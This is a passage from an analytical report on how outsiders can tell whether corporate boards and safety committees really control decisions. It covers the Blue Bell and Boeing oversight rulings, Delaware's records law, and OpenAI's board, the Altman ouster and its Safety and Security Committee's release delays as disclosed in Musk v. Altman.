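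The reporting deadline helped much less when executives ignored it. Nearly a quarter of executives still reported late between August 2002 and the end of 2004, and about 10% were more than a month late, according to University of Michigan News' *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options*.

### Dates around a model release

Decisions to release AI models have no equivalent of a daily share price. The motive for a false date would also be different. A company that misstated when its safety committee approved a model would probably want any date between the safety tests and the launch, so even a hundred launches might show no statistical pattern. Outsiders have to examine each launch separately for events in an impossible or suspicious order. This also applies to OpenAI's decisions of August and September 2026 about GPT-6 Astra.

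Dates from independent evaluators are probably the best substitute. Suppose a company announces that its committee approved a model on 10 May after reading an outside laboratory's results, but the laboratory logged their delivery on 14 May. Either the approval date is wrong or the committee had not seen the final results. A government testing agency could provide the same check by publishing when it received a model and when it reported its findings. These dates would show only the earliest day the committee could have read the results, not whether it did. They would be of little use if the evaluator tested an earlier version of the model or the company controlled when the evaluator could publish.

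Launch bookings can show when a company began to commit itself. If a venue reservation, a contract with a fixed start date or an advance briefing for journalists came weeks before the recorded approval, that would be a reason to doubt that the committee still had much choice. But companies also make provisional bookings, so the cost of cancelling matters more than the date. Suppliers and partners hold most of this evidence and have little reason to publish it.

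Some decisions may have no outside date to check against. A company that runs its own tests records both the date of the results and the date of the approval. A decision to use a model internally, or to skip a test, may leave no public trace. Requiring companies to file decisions with a regulator within two days would limit later rewriting. So would cryptographic time-stamping, which can show that a document existed by a certain moment. Dated signatures would also help.

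Even an accurate date would not show who made the decision. Comverse's directors could have dated every signature correctly and still approved a list that management had drawn up without them.

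## Blue Bell and Boeing: courts reading minutes for missing oversight

In two cases about deadly products, Blue Bell's ice cream, which caused a listeria outbreak, and Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, Delaware judges used the company's own board records to decide whether its directors had plausibly failed to oversee safety at all. The judges relied mostly on what was missing from the minutes. Both companies are Delaware corporations, as are OpenAI's for-profit company, Anthropic and Alphabet, so directors at all five have the same duties.

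### The duty of oversight and the right to records

Directors of a Delaware corporation must make a good-faith effort to oversee it. This duty comes from two rulings, *Caremark* (1996) and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can breach it by completely failing to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

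Boards that made some effort have usually won, even after serious harm. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Blue Bell ruling, Chief Justice Strine (2019) listed several examples. In *Stone*, a company had paid $50 million in fines because bank employees broke a bank secrecy law, but its board had set up a compliance programme. General Motors' directors defeated a claim over conduct that led to customers' deaths, because they too had a reporting system. A court even dismissed a claim over stock option backdating that management had deliberately hidden from the audit committee.

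Judges therefore look much more at whether directors tried to stay informed than at whether they made the decisions. A committee that received a safety report every quarter and approved everything would probably pass this test. Failing it is stronger evidence about who decided, because a board that never hears about a danger cannot have had real authority over the response.

The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can take over the claim only if they allege specific facts suggesting that most directors could not judge the matter impartially, for instance because they might be personally liable. They need those facts before discovery, when a court makes each side hand over its evidence.

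Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives shareholders the right to inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as valuing their shares or investigating mismanagement. For an investigation, they need some evidence of possible wrongdoing but do not have to prove it.

### What Blue Bell's minutes left out

The listeria outbreak of early 2015 killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder used Section 220 to get board records, then compared the minutes with the test results and inspection reports that had reached management.

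| Board meeting | What management had learned | What the minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2014 | An outside laboratory had reported likely listeria twice in the previous ten days | Nothing about listeria |
| 29 April 2014 | More positive listeria tests that month, and three results for other bacteria far above legal limits | Plant operations "discussed briefly", and a good report from the Texas environmental regulator |
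| 30 September 2014 | Repeated positive tests (ten over the whole year) | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | Regulators were looking into the recall |

The minutes for February and March 2014 did not mention listeria either. According to the complaint, the board did not discuss the problem until after the recall had begun. A month later, as the recall grew, the board passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

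The trial court dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and outside audits, and management regularly briefed the board on operations, so the judge thought the shareholder was really complaining about how well the system worked. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. No board committee covered food safety, the board had no schedule for discussing it, and no rule required management to report on it. Management had received warnings, but the minutes showed only favourable news reaching the board. Strine reasoned that the staff's compliance with regulations did not show that the board had a system of its own. General briefings were not enough either, because management is likely to mention operations at every board meeting of any company.

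At this stage, the court had to accept the shareholder's specific allegations and draw reasonable inferences in his favour. It decided that his claim was plausible and sent the case back so that he could seek more evidence, without finding that the directors had acted in bad faith.

Silence is stronger evidence when the minutes are otherwise thorough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a board with a working reporting system would discuss the positive tests at 80% of its meetings, and that its minutes record 80% of such discussions. The chance of finding no mention in six sets of minutes is then

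(1 − 0.8 × 0.8)^6 ≈ 0.2%

If the minutes record only 20% of such discussions, the chance is about 35%. Both figures treat the meetings as independent, although a secretary who left safety out once might well do so every time. Blue Bell's minutes did mention a good environmental report and a successful audit, so brevity does not explain the silence very convincingly. But the minutes alone cannot rule out that the secretary wrote down only good news.

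Another episode in the complaint is more direct evidence of who was in charge. In February 2016, after the outbreak, the board voted to separate the jobs of chief executive and chairman, both held by Paul Kruse. Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive. The board voted again, and all but two directors supported giving him back both jobs. An outsider who saw only the first vote would have taken it as good evidence that the board was independent.

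### What Boeing's board discussed, and what it said in public

Boeing's shareholders had much more material. They used Section 220 to get more than 44,100 documents, including directors' emails and the chief executive's monthly notes to the board. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) took the facts in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* from these documents and the shareholders' complaint.

Boeing's board approved the development of the 737 MAX in August 2011 and gave the chief executive authority over its final specifications. Three people at the meeting recalled no director asking whether fitting larger engines would affect safety. The engines tended to tilt the plane's nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. A false reading from a single sensor could activate the software. No board committee had aeroplane safety in its charter, and the internal body that handled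 employees' safety concerns had no way to report to the board.

The software contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

| Date | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2018 | The chief executive first told the board about the Lion Air crash, in a half-page email that called the fleet safe and did not mention MCAS |
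| 23 November 2018 | The board held its first call about the crash. Attendance was optional and nobody kept minutes |
| 16–17 December 2018 | The board allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and five more to eight "watch items", including factory delays |
| 24–25 February 2019 | The board decided to delay any investigation of its own |
| 13 March 2019 | The board discussed grounding the aircraft, after the US aviation regulator had already done so |
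| 28–29 April 2019 | The board spent about two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX |

The time allotted to the crash on the December meeting's agenda suggests that the board was not exercising oversight, though a bare list of topics would have given the opposite impression. The best surviving evidence of the November call is the talking points management prepared for it, which explained MCAS but also denied that Boeing had withheld information from customers. Because they were written before the call, they don't record what the directors asked.

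Boeing's lawyers pointed out that directors had visited factories, followed the aircraft's certification and seen slides that called safety an "enduring value". Zurn thought the board had followed certification mainly because it affected production schedules and revenue. She also held that, because Boeing had produced so many documents, it was reasonable to infer that any evidence helpful to Boeing but missing from them did not exist. If Boeing had an email in which a director demanded answers about MCAS, it had every reason to hand it over.

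The board's public account was different. In 2019, David Calhoun, then the lead director, gave a series of newspaper interviews. The company's stated aim was to present the board as "an independent body that has exercised appropriate oversight". Calhoun said the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the aircraft then. He also said it had met within 24 hours of the second crash and recommended grounding. Zurn called all of these statements false. An outsider with only the interviews could have learned a good deal about how Boeing wanted the board to look, but couldn't have checked Calhoun's claims, because the meeting dates and agendas were inside the company.

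The records also cast doubt on Boeing's account of its chief executive's exit. The board voted to remove him in December 2019 but publicly called his departure a resignation and later a retirement. One of the Israeli companies had similarly presented a forced exit as a new career move.

An email from another director, Arthur Collins, helped the shareholders' case for bad faith. Five days after the second crash, he proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He later recalled that when he and Calhoun were directors of another company, every board meeting there began with product safety. Zurn took this as evidence that directors knew what proper oversight involved and knew that Boeing's board fell short. This is awkward for other directors, because a sensible proposal for reform became evidence against the board.

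The ruling let the claim against the directors proceed on both grounds, the lack of a reporting system and the failure to respond to the first crash. It dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and the claim over the chief executive's departure package. Like the Blue Bell ruling, it addressed whether the allegations were sufficient. The case then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

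### Minutes that lawyers write for a future court

Law firms quickly turned these rulings into advice. After the Blue Bell decision, Jones Day's *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight* (2019) told boards to "be sure your efforts and records reflect this clear priority". Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) said the Boeing ruling had depended on what the board did not do, "or at least did not document doing", and reminded directors to document their oversight in a form they could give to shareholders.

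When boards follow this advice, a full set of minutes becomes weaker evidence of real authority. Suppose that minutes with a regular safety item were once 95% likely at a board with real authority and 50% likely at a figurehead board. An outsider who saw such minutes would raise their estimate that the board had real authority from 30% to about 45%. If lawyers now persuade nearly every board to add the item, and the figures become 99% and 95%, the estimate rises only to about 31%. These numbers are invented, but minutes are clearly weaker evidence when both kinds of board are almost equally likely to produce them.

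The best reply is that lawyers do not control every document. At Blue Bell, outside laboratories and government inspectors wrote the damaging reports. At Boeing, the shareholders had agendas, emails and the chief executive's notes from the time. A secretary can easily write that directors "discussed safety at length", but would find it harder to invent a director's question about a particular test when management would have had to answer it in writing and the laboratory has its own copy of the result.

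The advice may also produce some real oversight. A board that requires a safety report every quarter, even just for legal protection, makes it harder for management to withhold bad results. But neither ruling requires directors to do much with the report, so a board that always defers to management could still produce a thorough record.

### What shareholders can still get after 2025

The reply depends on shareholders getting the documents that contradict the minutes, and Delaware has made this harder. Section 220 used to leave "books and records" undefined. Courts usually granted access to minutes and board materials, and sometimes to emails and text messages. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) describes one such case, against Palantir in 2019. Informal messages were the exception even under the old law, as Morris James (2026) noted in a summary of a ruling made under it.

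Amendments to Delaware law signed on 25 March 2025 limited the term "books and records" to nine categories of mostly formal documents. According to Mondaq's *Dexit Strategy*, these include minutes and written consents of the board and its committees, and materials provided to the board. Magistrate Wright (2025) explained the new rules in *Robert F. Moran v. Unation, Inc*. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". To get anything outside the list, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

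Under these rules, Boeing's shareholders would probably still have received the agendas and minutes. The talking points for the November call might have counted as a substitute for minutes. But Collins's email to Calhoun and the plan for the newspaper interviews would probably have fallen outside the list. A court could also infer less from the absence of a helpful email, since the company did not have to produce emails. Shareholders could still get such messages in discovery, but only after surviving a motion to dismiss without them.

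The early rulings mostly fit this picture. In an August ruling, *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc*, Magistrate Mitchell (2026) ordered a healthcare company to produce minutes, written consents and materials its board had considered, but refused a request for emails and texts. For some of the decisions at issue, if the company could find no board records, it had to certify that none existed. That could be quite useful to someone asking whether a board decided, because it replaces an ambiguous gap in the records with a statement the company is accountable for.

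Shareholders have met the higher standard at least occasionally. In the Unation case, Wright granted nearly all the records a former chief executive requested, but the company had not defended itself, so the court accepted his allegations as true. In *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project*, another magistrate ordered some additional documents for valuing shares, according to *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026).

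A March 2026 Delaware Supreme Court ruling may also help shareholders at the start of the process. The court upheld a demand against Paramount that relied partly on news reports. It accepted "sufficiently reliable hearsay" as evidence of possible wrongdoing, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). The case predates the amendments, but similar reasoning could apply to an AI company if journalists reported, from confidential sources, that executives had bypassed a safety committee.

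### Who could use this against an AI company

Only shareholders can use Section 220 in this way, so journalists, regulators and the people a model might harm cannot unless they own shares. Anyone can buy a share in Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind. Many employees of AI companies receive options, but Mitchell held that an option holder has no inspection rights until the company issues the shares. Keesling had exercised his options in April 2025, but the board did not issue the shares until September. Two of his four demands failed because he served them before he owned any shares, and a third failed because he had not made it under oath.

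Shareholders can also waive their rights. Keesling's option agreement contained a clear waiver, but Mitchell refused to enforce it because Keesling had no lawyer, had not negotiated the clause and was unsure what he owned. A venture capital fund whose own lawyers negotiated a similar waiver would have a much weaker argument against enforcement, so the investors with the most money for a lawsuit may be the ones bound by waivers.

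Even if a shareholder's demand for records succeeds, the public might learn what the minutes contain only if the shareholder then sues. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2025) explained that companies can place reasonable limits on how shareholders use or distribute the records and can redact parts unrelated to the demand's stated purpose.

The bodies that matter most at AI companies may also keep their records separate from those of the company's board. Google's Launch Review forum approves model releases but does not appear to be a committee of Alphabet's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the company's board, although a shareholder might be able to obtain papers that management sends to both. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. A shareholder in OpenAI's for-profit company would probably have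 to show that the committee's papers had also gone to that company's board. The two delays that the committee requested became public through sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman instead.

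## OpenAI's board from 2022 to 2023: what it could see and what it could enforce

Musk v. Altman also produced sworn accounts of how OpenAI's board of directors worked before the Safety and Security Committee existed. That board had unusually strong powers on paper. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, sued over OpenAI's turn from a charity into a business. Lawyers questioned former directors and executives about the release of ChatGPT, two disputed safety reviews, and the dismissal of Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

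### The powers on paper

In 2019, OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company that could pay limited profits to investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) said that every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if this cost them their whole financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

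By November 2023 the board had six members, three of whom ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Under the bylaws, a majority could add or remove directors, according to *Non-profit motives*, a news analysis from that month. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, had a licence only for technology from before that point.

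A power that requires a majority vote is useful only when a majority might vote to use it. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025, Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. An outsider could have counted the departures but could hardly have known which directors were friendly with Altman.

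In describing these powers, OpenAI mentioned no duty on management to tell the board before it released a product.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto (2026) in The Verge. She said she wasn't surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Toner's account is more useful, because Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Toner had also given some of her account in a 2024 podcast, before Musk filed the lawsuit that went to trial.

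Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and they obviously knew about the launch. The directors who got no notice were from outside the company. OpenAI could therefore have truthfully announced in 2022 that members of its board knew about ChatGPT in advance.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the outside directors had formal authority over the launch but no chance to use it to ask for another test or a delay. Afterwards, they could only complain or order the company to withdraw a product that was already hugely popular.

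A fairly innocent explanation is that management may not have seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI presented as a research preview, as a matter for the board. But Toner described a habit, and a board that hears only about the launches management considers important has left the most important judgement to management. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that Altman testified he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings".

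### Two incidents at the Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models before release. It was not part of OpenAI's board of directors. Witnesses at the trial talked about two incidents that are easy to confuse.

In one case, Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think this version was very dangerous, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to know that people were following its safety processes reliably, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion"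 OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

Campbell's argument about precedent is good. If a company can skip the review because a model seems harmless, then whoever judged it harmless has taken over the reviewers' job. The reviewers' record also becomes misleading, since it covers only the models that reached them. OpenAI's directors controlled OpenAI but not Microsoft, so they could not simply have ordered a halt.

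The other incident almost certainly involved GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a much weaker source than a court transcript, adds that she then made sure the model went through the review. If that is right, the review took place because one executive checked what another had told her.

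Sutskever had cited the same dispute in a memo to the outside directors as an example of Altman lying. Under oath, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He also realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review, because his information was second-hand.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, claiming that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. He asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume that this was true. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion is sensible, but it is not evidence for Molo's claim, which conflicts with the report that Murati sent the model for review.

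Even a completed review may not have meant much at first. Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### Five days in November 2023

The board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and director because the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he was "not consistently candid" with it. Murati would become interim chief executive. Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job.

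OpenAI's announcement of Altman's removal was more informative than most corporate announcements. It said that the board had made the decision, gave an embarrassing reason and listed the four remaining directors. It did not report the vote, but outsiders could largely work it out. The board had six members, so a majority required four votes. Unless Altman or Brockman had supported the removal, all four of the others must have, including Altman's own chief scientist.

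OpenAI gave no example of a misleading statement by Altman, and did not say how long the board's review had taken or whether he had been able to reply. A spokesperson did not immediately respond when the Associated Press (2023) asked what the lack of candour was about. Employees and investors had only the board's word that Altman had not been candid, which probably made it easier for them to side with him.

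Sutskever's testimony makes the review sound less deliberative. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo, which he sent them by disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. The memo suggested people the directors might talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up. He had not spoken to several of the people named in it himself, which he said "didn't occur" to him. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

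The decision did not last. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman quit in protest and Murati moved to rehire Altman. On 19 November Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever, who disagreed, recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. The directors also briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

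On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

Dismissing a chief executive is about the strongest signal a board can give that it is not a rubber stamp. OpenAI's directors did so, and most of them lost their seats over it. An outsider would have been right to conclude on 17 November that this board could make its own decisions, but not that this one would last.

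The directors could remove Altman with a vote, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. OpenAI's employees had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their financial stakes. Those agreements did not stop them from resigning, and Microsoft offered to hire them as a group. In the Aghion and Tirole model, a project goes ahead once an informed board chooses it. OpenAI's staff could in effect overrule the board's choice, even though no bylaw gave them that right. Blue Bell's board had given way when just one person, its chief executive, threatened to resign.

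The directors had to take Altman back after deciding that they could not trust him to run OpenAI, which counts against the more charitable reading that they were still in charge when they reversed themselves. On that reading, they may have reasonably preferred a company run by Altman to no company at all. The old board also did not lose everything, since Altman came back without his board seat and an outside law firm then investigated what had happened.

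Secrecy probably hurt the board too. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". The directors might have predicted the reaction better if they had consulted more people, but each extra conversation would have increased the risk that Altman found out and organised against them. Any board that depends on management for information faces this problem when it is assessing management itself.

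### The WilmerHale review

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the investigation and chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of their findings. It did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted.

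According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the November statement had accurately described the old board's decision and its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and had not expected to destabilise the company. But they had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The review found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his board seat.

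WilmerHale's finding that the chief executive's conduct did not require removal does not imply that the old board exceeded its powers, because a board with broad discretion can dismiss a chief executive without being required to. The finding about the missing inquiry is more damaging, and Sutskever's later testimony supports it. That finding also shows that outsiders can infer little from a phrase like "deliberative review process", even when a law firm considered the statement containing it accurate.

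WilmerHale also found that the decision arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. That finding is compatible with the memo's section on the Deployment Safety Board, which was about whether Altman had told the truth about a review, not whether GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Such doubts are a safety problem for a board that learns about safety mainly from the chief executive, even if no particular product is unsafe.

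Outsiders have few ways to check the summary. Taylor and Summers joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. They recommended that the board endorse it, and they were two of the three directors who received that recommendation. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but was too far removed to judge the investigation. Publishing the report, with names removed where necessary, would have let readers see how the lawyers weighed the memo against Altman's answers.

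The new board set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, which gave directors a better way to learn about problems inside the company. Earlier staff had relied on a disappearing email.

### What the jury decided in Musk v. Altman

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping with the breach. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that former directors testified they had removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Altman acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" and a large difference of opinion, but denied intending to deceive anyone.

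OpenAI also called experts to rebut Schizer. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said Schizer was repeatedly wrong, including about whether the nonprofit had been treated fairly in its deals. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, testified that most of the nonprofits he had examined had less control over their for-profit subsidiaries than OpenAI's did, according to Local News Matters. Hemel's comparison is useful for judging the board's formal authority, but it does not address Toner's complaint that the directors were poorly informed.

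Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to the loss of their seats, and Altman was defending his reputation and his job. Sutskever is perhaps the most persuasive, because parts of his testimony hurt both Altman and himself. Although he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, he confirmed that he had believed Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", and then admitted how little he had checked.

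Sutskever's testimony under oath also corrected a press report. He confirmed a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article's claim that he had been waiting for the right board dynamics, but denied its claim that he had expected employees to cheer.

The jury did not rule on any of this because its nine members unanimously found, after less than two hours, that Musk had brought his trust and unjust enrichment claims too late. He had three years to bring the first and two years to bring the second, and he sued OpenAI on 5 August 2024. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* explained that the trust claim would therefore fail if he knew or should have known before 5 August 2021 that he had grounds for it. For unjust enrichment, the date was 5 August 2022. Timeliness was the first question on the verdict form, and the jurors' answer meant they had to skip all the others, according to Chakraborty,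 in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. The claim against Microsoft failed with the other two.

The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict immediately and dismissed the claims as "untimely", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk announced an appeal the next day, The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

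The verdict is therefore not evidence about whether OpenAI's board had real authority. ChatGPT's release and Altman's dismissal both came after the cutoff dates, so the jurors were deciding what Musk knew before either event. A verdict on the merits would not have settled the question either, because the main issues would have been whether Musk's $38 million in donations created a charitable trust, and whether the defendants breached it or unjustly enriched themselves. Nobody asked the jury whether the directors should have known about ChatGPT, or whether Altman had misled them about a safety review.

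### When the evidence became public

| Episode | What OpenAI made public at the time | Later evidence about who was in control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | The product | Toner's podcast interview in 2024, then testimony from former directors in 2026 |
| GPT-4 in Bing in India | No notice of a missed review | Campbell's testimony in 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's safety review | The product | Sutskever's deposition in October 2025 and Murati's, which the jury saw in 2026 |
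| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | The decision, a general reason and the remaining directors | The WilmerHale summary in March 2024, then Sutskever's deposition |

In October 2023, an outsider trying to tell whether this board controlled OpenAI's launches had little to go on except its published powers, which were impressive but misleading. The dismissal corrected part of that impression within a week, because a fight over who runs a company is hard to hide. The problem of what the directors knew took much longer to become public. Toner's account of ChatGPT came out more than a year after the launch, and the jury heard it under oath about three and a half years after the launch.

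Much of this came out only because Musk, a wealthy co-founder with a rival company, was willing to pay for a long lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers said after the verdict that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". If Musk's claims had been dismissed before the trial as filed too late, the jury would not have heard Campbell's testimony, or Zico Kolter's about the later safety committee.

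## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: two delays disclosed under oath

Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs a committee that OpenAI's new board set up in May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive. For two years, outsiders knew who sat on the committee and roughly what it could do, but not whether it had ever delayed a release.

### From giving advice to halting releases

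The committee began as an advisory body to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the committee, and Altman was one of its four directors. The other five original members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Six of the nine members were therefore Altman and people who ultimately reported to him. These six knew a lot about the company's safety processes, but they were largely reviewing their own work.

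OpenAI replaced this arrangement in September 2024. The new committee had four members, none of them employees: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Management would brief them on the safety tests for major releases. OpenAI said the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches and have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". The committee would also approve a new framework with success criteria for launches, so it could influence many releases without delaying any.

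The phrase "along with the full board" may mean that the committee could delay a launch alone, or that it needed the agreement of a board that included Altman. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the second arrangement would give the committee much less real authority. The unanimous written consent that set out the committee's powers, dated the day before the announcement, might show which reading is correct, but OpenAI has not published it. Altman, as a director, must have signed it, so management knows the limits of the committee's power.

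The fullest public account of these powers came from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) recorded what OpenAI promised in return for his not objecting. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with largely matching terms, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced the next day.

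Under the California agreement, the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the directors. On safety and security, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' financial interests.

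| Date | Members | Stated power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees | Make recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Four directors from outside management, with Kolter as chair | Delay a release, "along with the full board" |
| October 2025 | Kolter and three directors who also sit on the company's board | Require safeguards or halt a release |

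The change in the last row may not have been a large increase in power. In the agreement's wording, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and Kolter also said that the agreements largely confirmed existing powers (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The main change was that OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so it could no longer weaken the committee quietly. A lawyer for OpenAI signed the agreement, and the attorney general expressly relied on the company's statements being accurate. The agreement is therefore better evidence of the committee's formal authority than a blog post would be, though it doesn't show that the committee had ever used its powers.

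### What Kolter told the court

A few days after the agreements, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential, O'Brien reported. Outsiders could infer nothing from this, since a chair who never discusses the committee's work would give the same reply whether it had intervened ten times or never.

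Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter testified under oath as a defence witness called by OpenAI in Musk v. Altman. According to the trial transcript, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On "many other times", he said, the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

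Someone following the trial could easily have missed the two delays. KTVU, which had a reporter in the courtroom, did not mention them in its account of Kolter's testimony that day. It did report his statements that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that "it has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety".

### How much the testimony is worth

Kolter probably got the number of delays right. He was under oath, the other committee members and OpenAI's staff would know if he was wrong, and Musk's lawyers had reason to look for a mistake. But he wasn't a neutral witness. His reputation depends partly on the committee mattering, and OpenAI had called him to help answer the accusation that it put profit before safety. A witness in that position is more likely to choose favourable facts than to invent them, so the main uncertainty is how significant the two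 delays were.

Kolter did not name the models, give dates or reasons, or say how long the delays lasted, so they could have been as short as an afternoon or as long as two months. The agreement gives the committee authority to "require" safeguards, but Kolter said it had "requested" delays, as he had in the 2025 interview. He may just have been polite, since a request from a body that can withhold its approval is close to an order. Still, there is no public example of management having to comply when it wanted to refuse.

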